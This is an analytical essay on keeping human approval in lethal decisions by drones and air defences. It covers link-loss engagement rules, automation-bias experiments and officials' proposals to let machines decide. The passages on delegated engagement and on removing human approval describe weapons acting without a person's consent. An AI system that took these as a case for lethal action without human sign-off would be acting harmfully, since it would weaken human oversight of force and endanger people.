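The US Air Force has not solved the problem of operator workload. *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, said the mental load was "literally overwhelming the ability of our operators in real time". He was speaking about operators in general, before he turned to collaborative combat aircraft. He wants whoever makes the lethal decision to have a display as simple as a phone's, so that the choice is largely intuitive. Aerospace America reported that the two-against-two test at Eglin also focused mainly on workload, and that the team then recommended ways to show pilots what the software was going to do.

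A simpler display would save seconds, but it could also hide the reasons for doubt. A pilot who sees only a red symbol can approve the shot quickly, but might want to ask a question first if the display also showed that the symbol depends on one missing IFF reply.

### When the link fails

Jamming can cut a drone off from the person altogether, so an air force has to decide beforehand what the drone should do without contact. The safest rule for everyone else in the sky is to hold fire. But it lets the enemy disarm the drone with a jammer, and the enemy may then shoot it down or fly past it to attack whatever it was protecting. The operator who shot down PS752 broke this rule when he couldn't reach his command centre, but a software lock can enforce it on a drone.

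The drone could instead attack only targets that a person approved before the link failed. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 set this limit for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. A person still selects the target under this rule, but if the drone loses track of that target, it may later find a different aircraft and treat it as the approved one. After 30 seconds out of sight, an aircraft flying at 300 metres per second could be anywhere within 9 kilometres of where the drone last detected it, and after two minutes, anywhere within 36 kilometres. An air force could cancel the approval after a few seconds without a track, but an enemy could then force a cancellation by dropping behind a mountain.

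The most permissive rule, delegated engagement, lets the drone attack any aircraft it classifies as hostile within a set area and period. Its military advantage is that jamming no longer protects the enemy. Byrnes points out that commanders once had to give aircrews much freedom because doctrine dated from before live video. The comparison is helpful, but those crews could still change their minds when something looked wrong.

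Under this rule, the machine would take over when the evidence was getting worse. Jamming that blocks the pilot's permission may also block IFF replies and position reports from friendly aircraft. In the earlier war example, jamming reduced the probability that a flagged track was hostile from 99 percent to 90 percent. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the 2012 directive listed degraded communications among the causes of unintended attacks. A commander could lower the risk by limiting the rule to a short period and an area that no friendly aircraft would enter, probably minutes rather than hours in airspace over enemy territory.

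Devitt (2023) asks how people can remain responsible for weapons that act faster or slower than human thought. An armed patrol can do both, waiting for an hour and fifty minutes and then choosing a target in a fraction of a second. By then, the officer who approved the patrol may know nothing about what is in front of it.

People may also realise after the launch that the target is wrong. Stopping the corrections doesn't help, because an AIM-120 will still search near the last predicted point. A pilot could in principle send corrections that steer the missile away, or command it to self-destruct if it has that function, but air forces publish little about whether their air-to-air missiles allow either. In the example, the pilot would have about 23 seconds to do so if the missile stopped accepting commands once its own radar took over.

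An air force could use those seconds to launch first and let the pilot cancel the shot. It would keep its 6 kilometres, but if the link then failed, the missile would hit a target that nobody had approved.

### What approval has to achieve

Having time to approve a shot is of little use unless the person rejects wrong shots more often than right ones. In the war example, the software flagged 95 hostile aircraft for every one that was friendly or civil. Suppose a pilot rejects 20 percent of the correct recommendations and 90 percent of the wrong ones. If missing a hostile aircraft counts as one unit of harm and shooting down the wrong aircraft counts as 100, the pilot's approval avoids 90 units and adds 19 for every 96 recommendations. If the pilot can't tell correct recommendations from wrong ones and rejects 20 percent of both, it avoids 20 units and adds 19, so the approval step is hardly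 worth having.

Psychologists call relying too much on a machine's advice automation bias, and rejecting its good advice algorithm aversion. Experiments on both give some idea of which pilot is more realistic, though none tested fighter pilots approving long-range shots.

### Identifying aircraft with advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's armed forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten rounds with a 7- or 10-second limit and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, the person gave an answer, received a recommendation supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and the instructions described the adviser as either extensively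 tested or still in testing.

People changed their answers 23 percent of the time, and more often in the harder rounds. They followed the human most when the advisers were well tested, but preferred the AI when the advisers were still in testing. The estimated chance of changing an answer on an AI's advice was 20 percent for people with the least AI background, 25 percent for those with some, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to rely on it too much.

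Switching is an imperfect measure of bias, though, because some of the advice was right. The participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing between two answers, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The results are therefore a weak guide to what trained aircrew would do.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets did much better, getting 77 percent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the civilians. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the civilians.

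Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. The cadets' rate is encouraging for supporters of human approval, and is close to that of the careful pilot in the example, who let 10 percent of the wrong recommendations through.

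Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45 percent of the time, and conclude that aversion is more common than bias. That figure probably greatly overstates distrust, because it counts everyone who received correct advice and kept their first answer. The number of rounds analysed is about what one would expect if they included rounds in which the person was already right and the AI agreed. Kahn and colleagues also warn that people may have kept an answer because they were confident in it.

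The analysis left out the harder rounds, in which one feature was completely hidden and nobody could check the advice. This is a more serious problem for air combat, because a pilot looking at a distant track often can't check the advice either. People in the test also gave their own answer before seeing the advice, whereas a person approving a shot normally sees the machine's recommendation first. An air force could copy the experiment by asking pilots to label a track before they see the software's label, which would take a few of the 100 seconds.

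The experiment could not measure what happens when a machine raises no alarm and the person misses a problem, which is the mistake to expect from someone who only watches the machine and can veto its shots. The participants were also students answering a survey for a small amount of course credit, so they did not have a pilot's fear of being shot down.

### Soldiers judging strikes

Israeli researchers tested people with more direct experience of war. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who used a close replica of a real AI system for recommending targets. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if many civilians were likely to be harmed. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information about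 the target. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) writes that he and his co-authors found no automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

Some accounts of the war in Gaza suggest the opposite. The Israeli study itself mentions reports that many operators approved the suggestions of a system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds; a reader of Schneier (2026) quotes these reports in *AI for Military Support*. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong. Even if they were right, a quick approval doesn't prove the operator wasn't thinking, although 20 seconds is very little time to judge whether to kill someone.

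The Israeli study involved strikes on ground targets, and participants were most suspicious of the AI when civilian lives were at stake. Pilots over an empty ocean may feel less need to question a recommendation. If so, the low risk to civilians that makes delegation more acceptable in the air could also make human approval less careful.

People may even ignore the machine. In 2024, researchers in Canberra put participants in simulated battlefield scenarios and asked them to decide whether to shoot, with or without software that labelled what was on the screen. According to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, the results suggest that people don't always take such labels into account. Their judgement would then be independent, but the software would not be helping them.

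### Operators with seconds to object

Bode and Watts are much more pessimistic about human control. They catalogued 28 air defence systems from public sources and examined several shootdowns, including PS752 and the Patriot accidents of 2003. Several short-range systems react in about six seconds in automatic mode, and Russia's longer-range S-400 in nine or ten. Patriot operators have only a few seconds to veto a shot in automatic mode. As machines took over more of the work, the operators' role became smaller but harder, because they had to supervise a complicated process they no longer took part in.

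They argue that control is meaningful only if the operator understands how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, knows enough about the situation, and can question its choice. A fighter pilot could meet the first two conditions with good training and a working data link. Questioning the choice is harder when the pilot sees only what the software saw. Major McMullen, who runs the tests at Eglin, thinks trust will require that people can ask AI agents after a mission why they made a decision, as they ask pilots. That would help with later missions, but a pilot has only seconds to decide whether to approve a shot.

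Their evidence fits missile defence better than long-range air combat, where the pilot may have ten times as long. They also chose cases where something had gone badly wrong, so the study can't show how often operators stopped a mistaken shot. Drone Wars UK, a campaign group, helped publish the report, which calls for a new treaty. These limitations don't refute their account of the operators' position, which largely agrees with what Hawley saw during his decades with Patriot.

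After the 2003 accidents, Patriot crews had to get specific permission from an Air Force controlling authority before firing. Hawley, whom Bode and Watts quote, wrote that this "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for crews to wait for permission. Waiting would matter much less against an aircraft 100 kilometres away, so one rule for every target would be a poor choice.

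ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from an American advocacy group, also argues that oversight by someone who can only step in "collapses under realistic operational conditions", partly because of automation bias. The experiments with cadets and Israeli personnel count against automation bias as an explanation, but those participants had to give an answer each time, and a supervisor doesn't. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* instead criticizes the way software selects which options to show before the person sees any of them. Even a careful pilot who can reject a bad recommendation can't easily notice a friendly aircraft that the software has left off the display.

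People who think human approval is meaningless disagree about what to do. Bode and Watts want the law to protect the operator's role. An article in War on the Rocks argues that human control is sometimes an illusion that distracts from better safeguards, and that involving a person can make some weapons less effective. Its example is a ship defending itself faster than a person could. That is a much stronger case for removing the person than a long-range shot.

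### Officials on removing approval

Kendall is the most prominent supporter of eventually letting machines decide. After flying in an AI-controlled F-16 in 2024, he said he would trust the software to decide whether to launch weapons, though he also promised human oversight (KERO's *An AI-controlled fighter jet took the Air Force leader*). In July 2026, no longer in office, he said the military should "let the AI do it" once AI is better at deciding whom to kill than a person at their best and testing has given the military confidence in it (Air Force Times' *Let the AI do it*).

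His standard is sensible, but his examples are easy. One was a soldier on a range deciding whether to shoot at pop-up targets, and another was the F-16's performance in a practice dogfight. Neither involved a distant track of uncertain identity. His standard requires comparing machines with good crews as they identify the same aircraft from the same information, and nobody has published such a comparison.

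Deptula, who defended autonomous weapons in 2023, sounded more cautious in June 2026. He told Task & Purpose that what matters most is whether AI only helps people through the steps leading to an attack or takes control of them. He wants commanders and operators to retain appropriate human judgement over the use of force, which is also the Pentagon's official standard. According to the Department of Defense's summary, its 2023 directive requires designers to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". That wording does not explicitly require a person to approve every shot, and an officer who carefully sets a patrol's limits could arguably satisfy it.

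Even that standard could change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The memorandum allowed 90 days for the first update and requires a review every year (CSIS, *Defining Autonomy*). Senator Ruben Gallego warned the Pentagon in a letter against any revision that would reduce safeguards or commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement (Senator Ruben Gallego's office).

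A change in the rules could take effect quickly. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and that only doctrine and policy keep a person involved.
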